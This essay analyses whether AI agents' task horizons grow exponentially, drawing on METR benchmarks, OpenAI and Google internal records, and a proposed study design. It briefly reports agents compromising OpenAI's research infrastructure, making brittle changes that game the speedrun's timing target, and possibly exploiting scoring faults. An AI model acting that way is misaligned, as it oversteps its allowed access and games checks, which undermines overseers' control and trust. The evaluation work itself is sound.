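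These failures also appear in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that errors resembling self-conditioning played a part in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, because deciding whether a step was wrong takes judgment.

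Newer models have similar trouble keeping track of their work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests long sessions of data analysis and classifies the wrong answers. Errors specific to long work made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6. These errors included using the wrong version of an analysis and building on an earlier wrong result. Forgetting earlier information was less common. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the models failed or whether a longer session made failure more likely.

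It is unknown whether the effects seen in these controlled experiments persist in the best current models. Sinha and colleagues showed only in Qwen3 that reasoning removes self-conditioning, and the cliff appeared even in GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. Both studies used models from 2025. Serval's experiment is more recent, but he tested only Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched off. Late in the task, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made errors in recognising repeated codes about one twenty-eighth as often as the 8-billion-parameter model. However, it lost count in 2 of 20 runs, which the smaller model never did. Better models may therefore delay some of these failures until tasks are much longer, without eliminating them all.

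## Open-ended tasks and tasks that need judgment

The word lists and letter strings in those experiments have one correct answer, which a program can check immediately. METR's timed tasks are more realistic, but a program scores them too. Much paid work can't be checked this way. For example, a manager who asks for a plan to enter a new market may not know for a year whether it was good. If agents improve more slowly at such work, the reliability-lag account could be right even while horizons on timed tasks keep doubling.

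### What timed suites leave out

Kwa and colleagues (2025) listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how far it can depend on value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. These conditions differ greatly from those of an engineer repairing a payment system while customers use it and colleagues edit the code.

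An agent can also get the right result and still make a serious mistake. ShellBench, a benchmark published in November 2026, gives agents personal tasks in an environment of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, citing TechCrunch, reports that about 10% of attempts with broadly the right result still broke at least one safety criterion. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40% of cases, and on another they overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 80%. A program that checked only the main result would have counted some of these attempts as successes.

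When METR announced its first results in March 2025, it wrote that agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. ShellBench tests similar work, and the best model on it, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three of its runs.

Clear instructions also make a large difference. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra guessed in early 2026 that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. METR's estimate for the best model was then about 12 hours on its own suite, where the instructions are less precise. Cotra's guess is based on a few striking examples, but it suggests that some settings suit agents better than the timed suite does.

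Outside such suites, human time may not predict which tasks agents find hard. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa cited OpenAI's finding that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation. A time horizon has little meaning for tasks if success does not fall as they get longer.

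### Witkin's critique and METR's evidence

In January 2026, Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He credits METR with disclosing the five differences but thinks it drew the wrong conclusion from them. METR had scored its tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks are closer to real engineering work.

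METR found, however, that agents improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Both can be right, because Witkin's point is about the level of success in 2025 and METR's is about the rate of improvement. The 30% figure also does not measure the effect of messiness alone, because an agent with a one-hour horizon will do badly on any group of tasks that mostly take several hours, however tidy they are.

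The similar pace may partly reflect how METR chooses tasks. Kwa's note says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. The suite is therefore less likely to include kinds of work where nobody expects progress that soon. Models could improve as fast on the suite's messy tasks as on its tidy ones even if they improve more slowly on messy work in general.

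Witkin also objects to METR's data. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's suite, have public solutions, which models may have memorised during training. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorisation would make the measured horizons too long. It would also make growth look too fast if newer models had memorised more than older ones, but Witkin does not show that they had.

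He also objects that METR timed only about three people per task, recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work. However, METR also paid successful engineers a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest received a second bonus calculated at the full rate. For an engineer on $80 an hour and a task that averages five hours, these bonuses are $200 and $400, so an extra hour of slow work earns $80 but may cost the engineer the $400 bonus.

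If METR's contacts are faster than typical engineers, recruiting through them could bias the times in the opposite direction. Either bias would affect the length of the horizons more than their growth, as ErnestScribbler found for other errors in the human times. Witkin's critique is therefore a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job an employer can hand to an agent, but a much weaker argument that the horizon has not grown exponentially.

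### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's update of 20 November 2026 more directly tested work that needs judgment. Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research alongside the longer timed tasks of TH2. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with humans' performance.

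The models did worse than humans at scoring the arguments. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America, which relays these ratings from MIT Technology Review, also reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. METR's ratings are the better guide to the trend because they compare models from two dates.

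The ratings show improvement but not how fast it was. They only rank designs by quality, so the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be compared with a doubling of the time horizon. For that comparison, METR would also need to know how long a person takes to produce a design of the same quality. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

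Progress on these tasks may be slower because reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. How much slower it is depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

### The expenditure horizon

Research often has a measurable result but no natural pass mark. An engineer who makes a program 3% faster, for example, has neither passed nor failed. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring such work by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. The measure relies on the assumption that agents make quick early gains and then run out of ideas sooner than people do.

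METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The hardware and the accuracy the model must reach in predicting text are fixed, but contestants can change almost everything else about the training. They set 82 successive records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

#### The human cost of a 1% gain

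To estimate how much human effort such gains take, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They estimated that they had worked about 140 hours in total on six records, for a combined gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. An AI model used the code and discussions to estimate the effort behind all the records, and arrived at 10 hours per 1%. It had underestimated the contributors' hours on the six records, and correcting for this raised its estimate to 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

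The true time per record could easily be higher. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, which METR left out. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported.

#### What the agents achieved

METR started six models from record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 graphics processors for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and computing time. METR then reran the promising solutions at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that picks the best of many results tends to pick lucky ones.

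The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns, so both had an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, made training about 1.5% faster, saving just over a second, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

A continuous score shows these differences, which a pass mark would hide. If METR had required a 2% gain, all six models would have failed, and GPT-5 would have looked no worse than Opus 4.8. If it had required 0.5%, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would have looked equally good. A continuous score uses the size of each gain, so researchers need fewer runs to detect a difference between models. Plotting the score against spending also means they don't have to choose a single budget, which can determine whether an agent passes.

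The horizon in dollars still depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's alternative estimates show.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs $2,500 per 1% gain, a horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a gain of 1.3%. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizon is more than four times as long, but the gain is only 1.4%. Opus 4.8 had almost stopped finding improvements, so the higher price mostly raised the dollar value of the same small gain. The gain is therefore a steadier measure than the horizon, at least when human work isn't very cheap.

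More spending would probably not have helped much. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better harness could reduce this cost, but it does not expect cheaper runs to achieve much larger gains. Its explanation is that agents can find only the easier improvements, so a second run has few left to find, whereas a person can find harder ones.

METR concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to the speedrun, to which people had contributed about $250,000 worth of work. But the result does not show that agents are much worse at research than on timed tasks. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, and the best model METR had timed by then had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The two figures measure different things, though, and the other assumptions in the table would put the first figure anywhere from under one hour to 96 hours.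 METR also did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI.

### What maintainers and authors accept

An agent's work may pass tests that miss what an expert cares about. The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed ten changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged seven of them good enough to merge into the shared code. The maintainer described only three of the seven as "good optimization". The other four were narrower adjustments.

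Timing a program doesn't show whether a change is too brittle to keep. The maintainer rejected two changes that he or she considered too brittle, though both saved time on this particular target. Opus 4.8 made the program continue past its planned end and stop at the first check that met the accuracy target. GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once it was almost accurate enough. A third rejected change had no effect on speed.

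METR estimates that the changes worth merging account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those changes alone give gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human work at METR's rate. The maintainer also found most of what the agents tried unoriginal. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which combined a few settings in different ways, while people more often contribute changes that are also useful for other models.

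One maintainer's review of ten changes is limited evidence. METR gives no acceptance rate for human submissions, so the 70% does not show how much worse the agents were than people. People also often fail at this task, and the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. But the review shows that a score based only on training time would have overstated the useful gain by two thirds for Opus 4.8 and by a factor of two for GPT-5.5.

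The gap was wider in a study of complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can carry out a project without producing research that experts accept.

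### A fixed delay or slower growth

All these results show that agents do worse when quality is harder to check. This gap fits the steady exponential account if progress on open-ended tasks trails progress on easily checked ones by a constant delay, and the reliability-lag account if the delay grows.

A single measurement can't show whether an agent's horizon on open-ended work trails its horizon on timed tasks by a fixed delay or grows more slowly, because the agent's results today would be the same in both cases. Suppose the open-ended horizon is a sixteenth of the timed horizon, and the timed horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A fixed delay would be four doublings, or a little over 14 months, and both horizons would grow about tenfold in the next year. If the open-ended horizon instead takes twice as long to double, it would grow only about threefold.

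ShellBench, the comparison on philosophical arguments and the study by Kirgis and colleagues each give a result for only one date. METR's analysis of messy tasks covers several generations of models and supports a fixed delay, but only for work that a program can score. The ratings of evaluation design cover two dates a year apart and show clear progress, but their scale can't measure how fast it was.

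The expenditure horizon is the closest thing to a numerical trend on open-ended work. It rose from zero for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8 in 2026. A doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their results could be compared with the first positive values.

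The measurement is hard to repeat because the contest changes as agents take part in it. Record 78 already contained some improvements by AI, and each one leaves fewer for the next agent to find. Starting from a later record could therefore make a better agent look worse. If METR keeps using the same record, newer models may have seen the later solutions in training, which would make them look more capable than they are. METR found such contamination when it started agents from a much older record.

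Naam instead uses companies' internal records to argue that the gap is widening. OpenAI, for example, has estimated its agents' success on its own research tasks at several dates in 2026.

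## Records of AI work inside companies

OpenAI's figures cover requests its own researchers made during their work. No evaluator picked the tasks or cleaned up the instructions. OpenAI first published success rates for January to July on 6 September 2026, and extended them on 18 November.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage data cover most of their work with coding agents. For the September post, OpenAI had an AI agent classify how tasks turned out, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. METR, by contrast, timed people on most of its tasks.

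OpenAI dropped any point on its monthly chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, the recorded rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Tasks such as choosing a research direction are the most likely to have an uncertain outcome, so these records, like benchmarks, probably over-represent work that is easy to check.

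Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths. But over the last six months of the data, people still intervened to steer the agent at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The November figures are stricter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that they count only tasks agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI gives these rates for two task lengths.

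| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September and November series can't be joined into one line because they differ in whether they count successes that needed help. Suppose agents succeed on half of all tasks of four to eight hours, but need help in 60% of those successes. The success rate is 50% if help is allowed and 20% if it isn't, so a chart that switched from the first count to the second would show a drop even if the agents' performance hadn't changed.

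Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, describes the 25% figure as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but under OpenAI's definition that 75% would include any task an agent finished after a person stepped in.

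### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced for general use on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that some components of AI research at the company are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but that the research process has not accelerated significantly from end to end. Both can be true because a project speeds up only as much as its slowest parts allow.

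Ramez Naam, a commentator who publishes his own newsletter, compares both companies' charts with benchmark trends in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one in the company's chart to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and for faults in the agents' tools. He says uncertainty about these allowances doesn't change his main conclusions much.

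He converts benchmark scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points. The horizons he gets are about 8.8 hours, which is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI, and about 6.2 hours, which is 41 times as long as the one at Google. AI 2027, a scenario he also criticises, is too high by more than a factor of 100.

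Neither side of the comparison was measured directly at 8.8 hours. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of that, though the agents at OpenAI in October included newer models than Mythos Preview. The difference between 9 and 16 minutes doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's, because Naam increased only OpenAI's figure and the two companies' researchers make different requests.

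### Whose time counts

METR's human times are for people new to a project, while a company's estimates may be for its own staff, who already know the code. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and points out that his gaps, 33-fold and 41-fold, are much larger. A tenfold correction would still remove most of each gap, leaving factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. The table uses the range measured by Kwa and colleagues, who found that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same code changes.

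| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in Naam's reading | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| The same horizon if outsiders take 5 times as long | 1 hour 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| The same horizon if outsiders take 18 times as long | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% horizon implied by benchmarks | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Remaining gap | 2 to 7 times | 2 to 8 times |

This correction assumes that the companies' estimates are for insiders. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If it means a newcomer, Naam's gaps need no correction. The range of 5 to 18 comes from a small set of tasks in one organisation's code.

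A constant difference between insiders and outsiders would not change how fast the horizon doubles. Naam's case against the exponential forecasts therefore depends on his other claim, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmarks implied.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a somewhat longer period. Each rate can be assigned to the midpoint of its task-length band on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A log-logistic curve, the shape METR uses, then passes exactly through each month's two points.

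| Rates used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March (23% and 13%) | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October (46% and 35%) | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| October, if the second rate were 30% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 36 minutes |

Taken literally, these estimates imply that the 50% horizon doubled every five months and the 80% horizon every 19 months. The reliability-lag account predicts this pattern. The October value for the 80% horizon matches Naam's figure, but partly by coincidence, because only his allows for faulty requests.

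The last row shows how fragile the 80% estimate is by changing the October success rate on the longer tasks from 35% to 30%. This makes the curve steeper, and extending it to shorter tasks puts the 80% horizon at 36 minutes, more than double the original estimate. Growth at 80% is then about as fast as at 50%. A five-percentage-point change in one band is enough to remove the apparent lag because both bands are far from the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

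The 50% horizon is more dependable, at least in October, when it lies inside the shorter band. At 2 hours 13 minutes, it is about one-eighteenth of the work week reported for timed tasks. A gap that large is at the edge of what insiders' familiarity with the code could explain by itself. The horizon doubles every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months reported for timed tasks, but it still grows more than fivefold a year.

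Impossible requests also lower the 80% horizon substantially. If a tenth of requests at every length were impossible, the October curve for the rest would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could succeed on 80% of requests at any length. The recorded 80% horizon can therefore stall because researchers send more requests that no one could fulfil as written.

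Naam's window, from June to October, is even shorter. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, it should have roughly doubled in those four months. In the example above, a change of five percentage points in one band also changed the estimate by a factor of about two.

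Working conditions at OpenAI also changed midway through this period. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training and then restored it with significant restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could run the Astra model only in higher-security environments. Teams had to rebuild some of their workflows. Agents that lost access to familiar tools or faced new restrictions may have needed more help with the same tasks, in which case the success rate for those months would understate their progress.

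### When the mix of tasks changes

People choose what to delegate, and they are likely to choose harder work as agents improve, which could hide progress. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks of two to four hours in March, most of them routine, such as repeating a familiar analysis on new data. By October, they have a better agent and trust it with more unfamiliar problems.

| Kind of task | March: completed | October: completed |
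|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40 of 80 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Unfamiliar | 2 of 20 (10%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The agent has improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, but the recorded completion rate hasn't changed. With March's mix of tasks, the October agent would have completed 62 of 100. Sorting tasks by length wouldn't reveal the improvement, because every task in the example is in the same length band.

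OpenAI warned in November that its success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed what they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. OpenAI's September data suggest a shift toward work that agents do well. All kinds of agent use grew between January and August, with especially notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November.

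A change in the mix of requests could account for much of the 22 to 23 point rise in success rate that OpenAI recorded. For example, if requests consisted only of monitoring, at 79% success, and inference code, at 25%, an increase in monitoring from a fifth of requests to half would raise the overall rate by 16 points, from 36% to 52%, even if the agent got no better at either. Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped delegating the rest.

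Evidence that people delegate longer tasks does not settle which effect is stronger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Heavier use alone could produce such a rise. If one request in 1,000 is that long, a user who sends 10 requests has a 1% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 100 has a chance of almost 10%. OpenAI's researchers also report delegating longer and higher-level work, but longer tasks affect the rate within a band only if the tasks in that band also become harder.

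Researchers at OpenAI also use agents much more than before. From May to October, agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. Someone running 16 agents can use some of them to try ideas that will probably fail, and has less time to write careful instructions for each agent. Both would lower the success rate even if the agents were just as capable. But that person may also intervene less often in tasks that would have succeeded anyway, which would raise the rate of unaided success.

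The evidence therefore supports Naam's warning against treating benchmark horizons as the length of task a company can delegate. His claim that the gap is widening is plausible, and the flatter October curve is some evidence for it. But the published rates don't show whether progress slowed or the mix of tasks became harder.

### What the records add and what they leave out

Company records can show how often people have to step in to help an agent when instructions are vague and tools break, which a benchmark with fixed instructions can't. They can also show whether researchers change how they work. At OpenAI, fewer questions are being asked in one of the main internal technical support channels, and the company knows of no other channel run by people that has taken over the traffic. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers with experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped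 holding them.

In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. Their colleagues complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is therefore a poor measure of how useful an agent is when someone reviews its work, though it matters a great deal if the agent is to be left alone for a week.

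To show whether agents are improving more slowly on real work, the companies would have to publish monthly success rates for each combination of task length and kind of work, with the number of tasks in each. Anyone could then recalculate the trend for an unchanged mix of tasks, as in the invented example. The data would need to include tasks of a few minutes, where the 80% horizon lies, and tasks with uncertain outcomes. The companies would also need to count successes with and without help separately, using the same method every month.

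Such tables would still miss changes in difficulty within a kind of work. OpenAI could check for these by saving a sample of requests from March, with the code as it was then, and giving them to each new agent. It could also ask staff and outside engineers to complete some of the tasks, so that readers could convert its estimates into METR's. People could check a sample of the classifier's verdicts from each month. Publishing success rates and times would reveal much less about a company's research than the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, a redaction thezvi regrets.

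## A study that would separate the accounts

Company records combine changes in the agents with changes in what people ask them to do. A benchmark avoids this by giving every agent the same tasks, and one built to compare the four accounts could measure what METR's suite and the companies' charts do not. It would need hundreds of new tasks and more than 10,000 hours of human work, and its designers would have to set the rules before the first run.

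### The same project at several lengths

METR's data cannot separate a task's length from its difficulty. Zhao suggests doing so with nested versions of one task, each starting from the same point and requiring more work than the last.

One example is an eight-hour project in which an agent moves a shop's sales records to a new database. The one-hour version requires only a correct list of which old field matches which new one. The two-hour version adds writing a program that converts the records. The four-hour version adds running that program and checking every total, and the full version adds switching the shop's invoices to the new system. A scoring program grades each version separately.

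Suppose an agent completes the one-hour versions of such projects 90% of the time. If the projects are equally hard, its success rate on the longer versions depends on how the hazard changes as it works. The table uses Zhao's exponent a, which is 1 for a constant hazard.

| Hazard during the project | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (a = 0.5) | 90% | 86% | 81% | 74% |
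| Constant (a = 1) | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| Rising (a = 2) | 90% | 66% | 19% | Under 1% |

These rows are so far apart that a few dozen projects would show which is closest. A rising hazard could come from the agent's earlier work or from a harder second half, so some runs should start halfway, from work that a person has finished correctly. If the agent completes the second half 80% of the time from that start but only 60% after its own successful first half, its earlier work is causing the extra failures, perhaps because old results clutter its context window or the first check missed a flaw. If both figures are 60%, the second half is harder.

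The study also needs both easy and hard projects at each length, matched so that they take people about the same time. An engineer who specializes in tax law may convert tax records as quickly as another engineer converts plain invoices, although the tax records demand more knowledge. If new agents improve only on the easy projects, their longer horizons show persistence at familiar work more than the ability to do harder work.

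Chen and colleagues separate length from a third property, the amount of text a model has to process at once. This amount can be small in a long project if the harness summarises earlier steps, and it can be large in a short project. Adding irrelevant files to some copies of a project would measure the effect of the amount of text without changing the work.

### Human attempts and expert graders

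METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used estimated human times for most of its longest tasks. Measured times take less work to collect with nested versions of a project, because a person who works through the full project also supplies a time for every shorter version.

The organisers should also record failed human attempts, including how long each lasted and why it ended, to give a human success rate at every task length. In the exchange under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the analyst who compares agents with people at each length agrees that METR needs better human results. A stronger human baseline moved the estimated date when agents match people from early to late 2026. Recorded failures would let anyone check whether agents have matched people yet.

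The study should include some projects whose results no program can score, such as designing a new evaluation. People could spend 2, 8 or 32 hours on the same assignment, and experts would compare their designs with the agents' without knowing who made which. If the experts prefer an agent's design to 70% of the two-hour designs and 30% of the eight-hour ones, its horizon on this work is about four hours. Repeating the comparison for each generation of agents would show how long the horizon takes to double on open-ended work.

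A few of these projects should also delay the feedback. An agent might design an evaluation in January, which the experts would judge in April by trying it on models released in between. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's recent move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work is needed, according to Newsroom America. Developers should not see the experts' criteria, because Chen and colleagues warn that the scores used to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress.

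### Rules for the runs

Every project should get the same number of runs, whatever their outcome. In Zhao's examples, the one-run and two-run success curves are truly one doubling apart. Repeating hard long tasks more often than other tasks raises the estimate to 1.14 doublings, and dropping the tasks that every model or no model completes raises it to 1.69, so either practice could hide a rising hazard.

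Running each project four times, twice on one day and twice on another, would show whether runs on the same day agree more often than runs on different days. These runs would also test Zhao's formula, under which requiring three successes shifts the curve 1.58 times as far as requiring two. On TH1.1, the two kinds of estimate differed significantly for 5 of 20 models. To measure consistency more closely, the organisers could choose 60 projects at random and run each one 20 times.

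#### Planted errors

Zhao also suggests inserting errors on purpose. An agent might continue the database project from a correct halfway point in some runs and from the same point with one wrong conversion rule in others. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time from the correct version and 60% from the faulty one. If the error ruins the project unless the agent repairs it, the agent repairs three quarters of such errors.

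If an agent repairs 75% of the planted errors and its successor repairs 90%, the share left in place falls from a quarter to a tenth. If the successor's own errors are like the planted ones, its horizon grows 2.5-fold even though it makes as many errors as before. The study could therefore show whether horizons grow because agents make fewer mistakes or because they repair more of them.

Some planted errors should make a test fail at once, and others should be silent, passing every test. A harmless edit of the same size would show whether the change itself disturbs the agent. Agents can't undo deleting a backup or sending an email, so the study would count how often they make such mistakes. If several generations of agents miss the same kind of silent error equally often, that kind of error may set the minimum error rate that the ceiling account requires.

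#### Cheating, budgets and old models

Reviewers need one written rule for cheating. The simplest is to count each run in which an agent cheats as a failure, and also to report the horizon with those runs left out. If an agent exploits a fault in a scoring program, the organisers should repair the program and rerun every agent on that project.

The budget for each task should rise with the time a human would need, because a fixed budget could run out on the longest tasks and create a false ceiling. According to The Decoder, METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for human work in its speedrun test. At that rate, an eight-hour project would get $1,200. OpenAI reports that its median researcher already used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices.

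All agents should use one common harness and, on some projects, also their developers' own harnesses. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem how much of agents' ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. If the horizon grows only with the developers' harnesses, that would suggest the growth comes from better software around the model.

The organisers should also rerun GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the leading models released since, so that switching to a new suite does not change the slope, as the switch to TH1.1 did. They must finalise the list of models before anyone sees results, because adding unreleased models can change the apparent trend, as thezvi notes about Anthropic's models.

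### How many tasks

An agent with success rate q completes n independent tasks in a row with probability q^n. An unbroken series of successes shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at least q once q^n is 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln q.

This gives 299 tasks for 99%, 14 for 80% and 5 for 50%. A single failure raises these numbers considerably. The last two columns show the human work required for a series of eight-hour tasks with no failures. They assume four attempts at each task, which Fithian and Nguyen give as METR's typical number, and pay of $50 an hour, METR's minimum.

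| Success rate to show | Tasks, no failures | Tasks, one failure | Human hours | Human pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 160 | $8,000 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 448 | $22,400 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 1,888 | $94,400 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 9,568 | $478,400 |

An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time can still miss the 99% mark, because its chance of completing all 299 tasks is 74%. If one task in 200 is faulty, even a perfect agent's chance is only 22%, so at least one person should complete each task before it goes into the suite.

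Repeating a few tasks is much cheaper than testing hundreds of different ones, but it can't replace them. Suppose an agent always fails the same 5% of eight-hour tasks, because they need something it can't do, and always completes the rest. If it is tested 10 times on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks, it has a 21% chance of succeeding in all 300 runs. With 299 different tasks, its chance of completing them all is about 1 in 5 million.

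Similar tasks cause a milder form of the same problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families, each with 1 to 20 related tasks. If an agent always got the same result on every task in a family, success on the whole suite would count as 80 trials and show only that the agent's success rate is at least 96%.

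Three hundred different eight-hour projects would therefore make a good core for the study. Timing people on them would take 9,600 hours and also give times for 300 tasks at each shorter length. Extending 30 of the projects to 40 hours would add 3,840 hours. The total would be 13,440 hours, about five times the human time used for METR's 2025 paper, and would cost $672,000. The agents could cost more than the people, since four runs of each eight-hour project would cost $1.44 million per agent if every run used the full $1,200.

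A suite of this size could also detect a reliability lag. Suppose the best agent has METR's usual steepness and a 50% horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. A year later, its successor would fail 3.4% of eight-hour tasks if every horizon had grown at the same pace, and 6% if the 99% horizon took twice as long to double. That is about 10 failures versus 18 among 300 projects, but only 2 versus 4 among 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

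### When the growth curves separate

The study also has to run long enough for the growth curves to differ. Take an exponential and a sigmoid that both stand at 40 hours today and both currently double every 3.6 months. If 40 hours is a fraction u of the sigmoid's ceiling, then after n doublings the exponential is higher by a factor of

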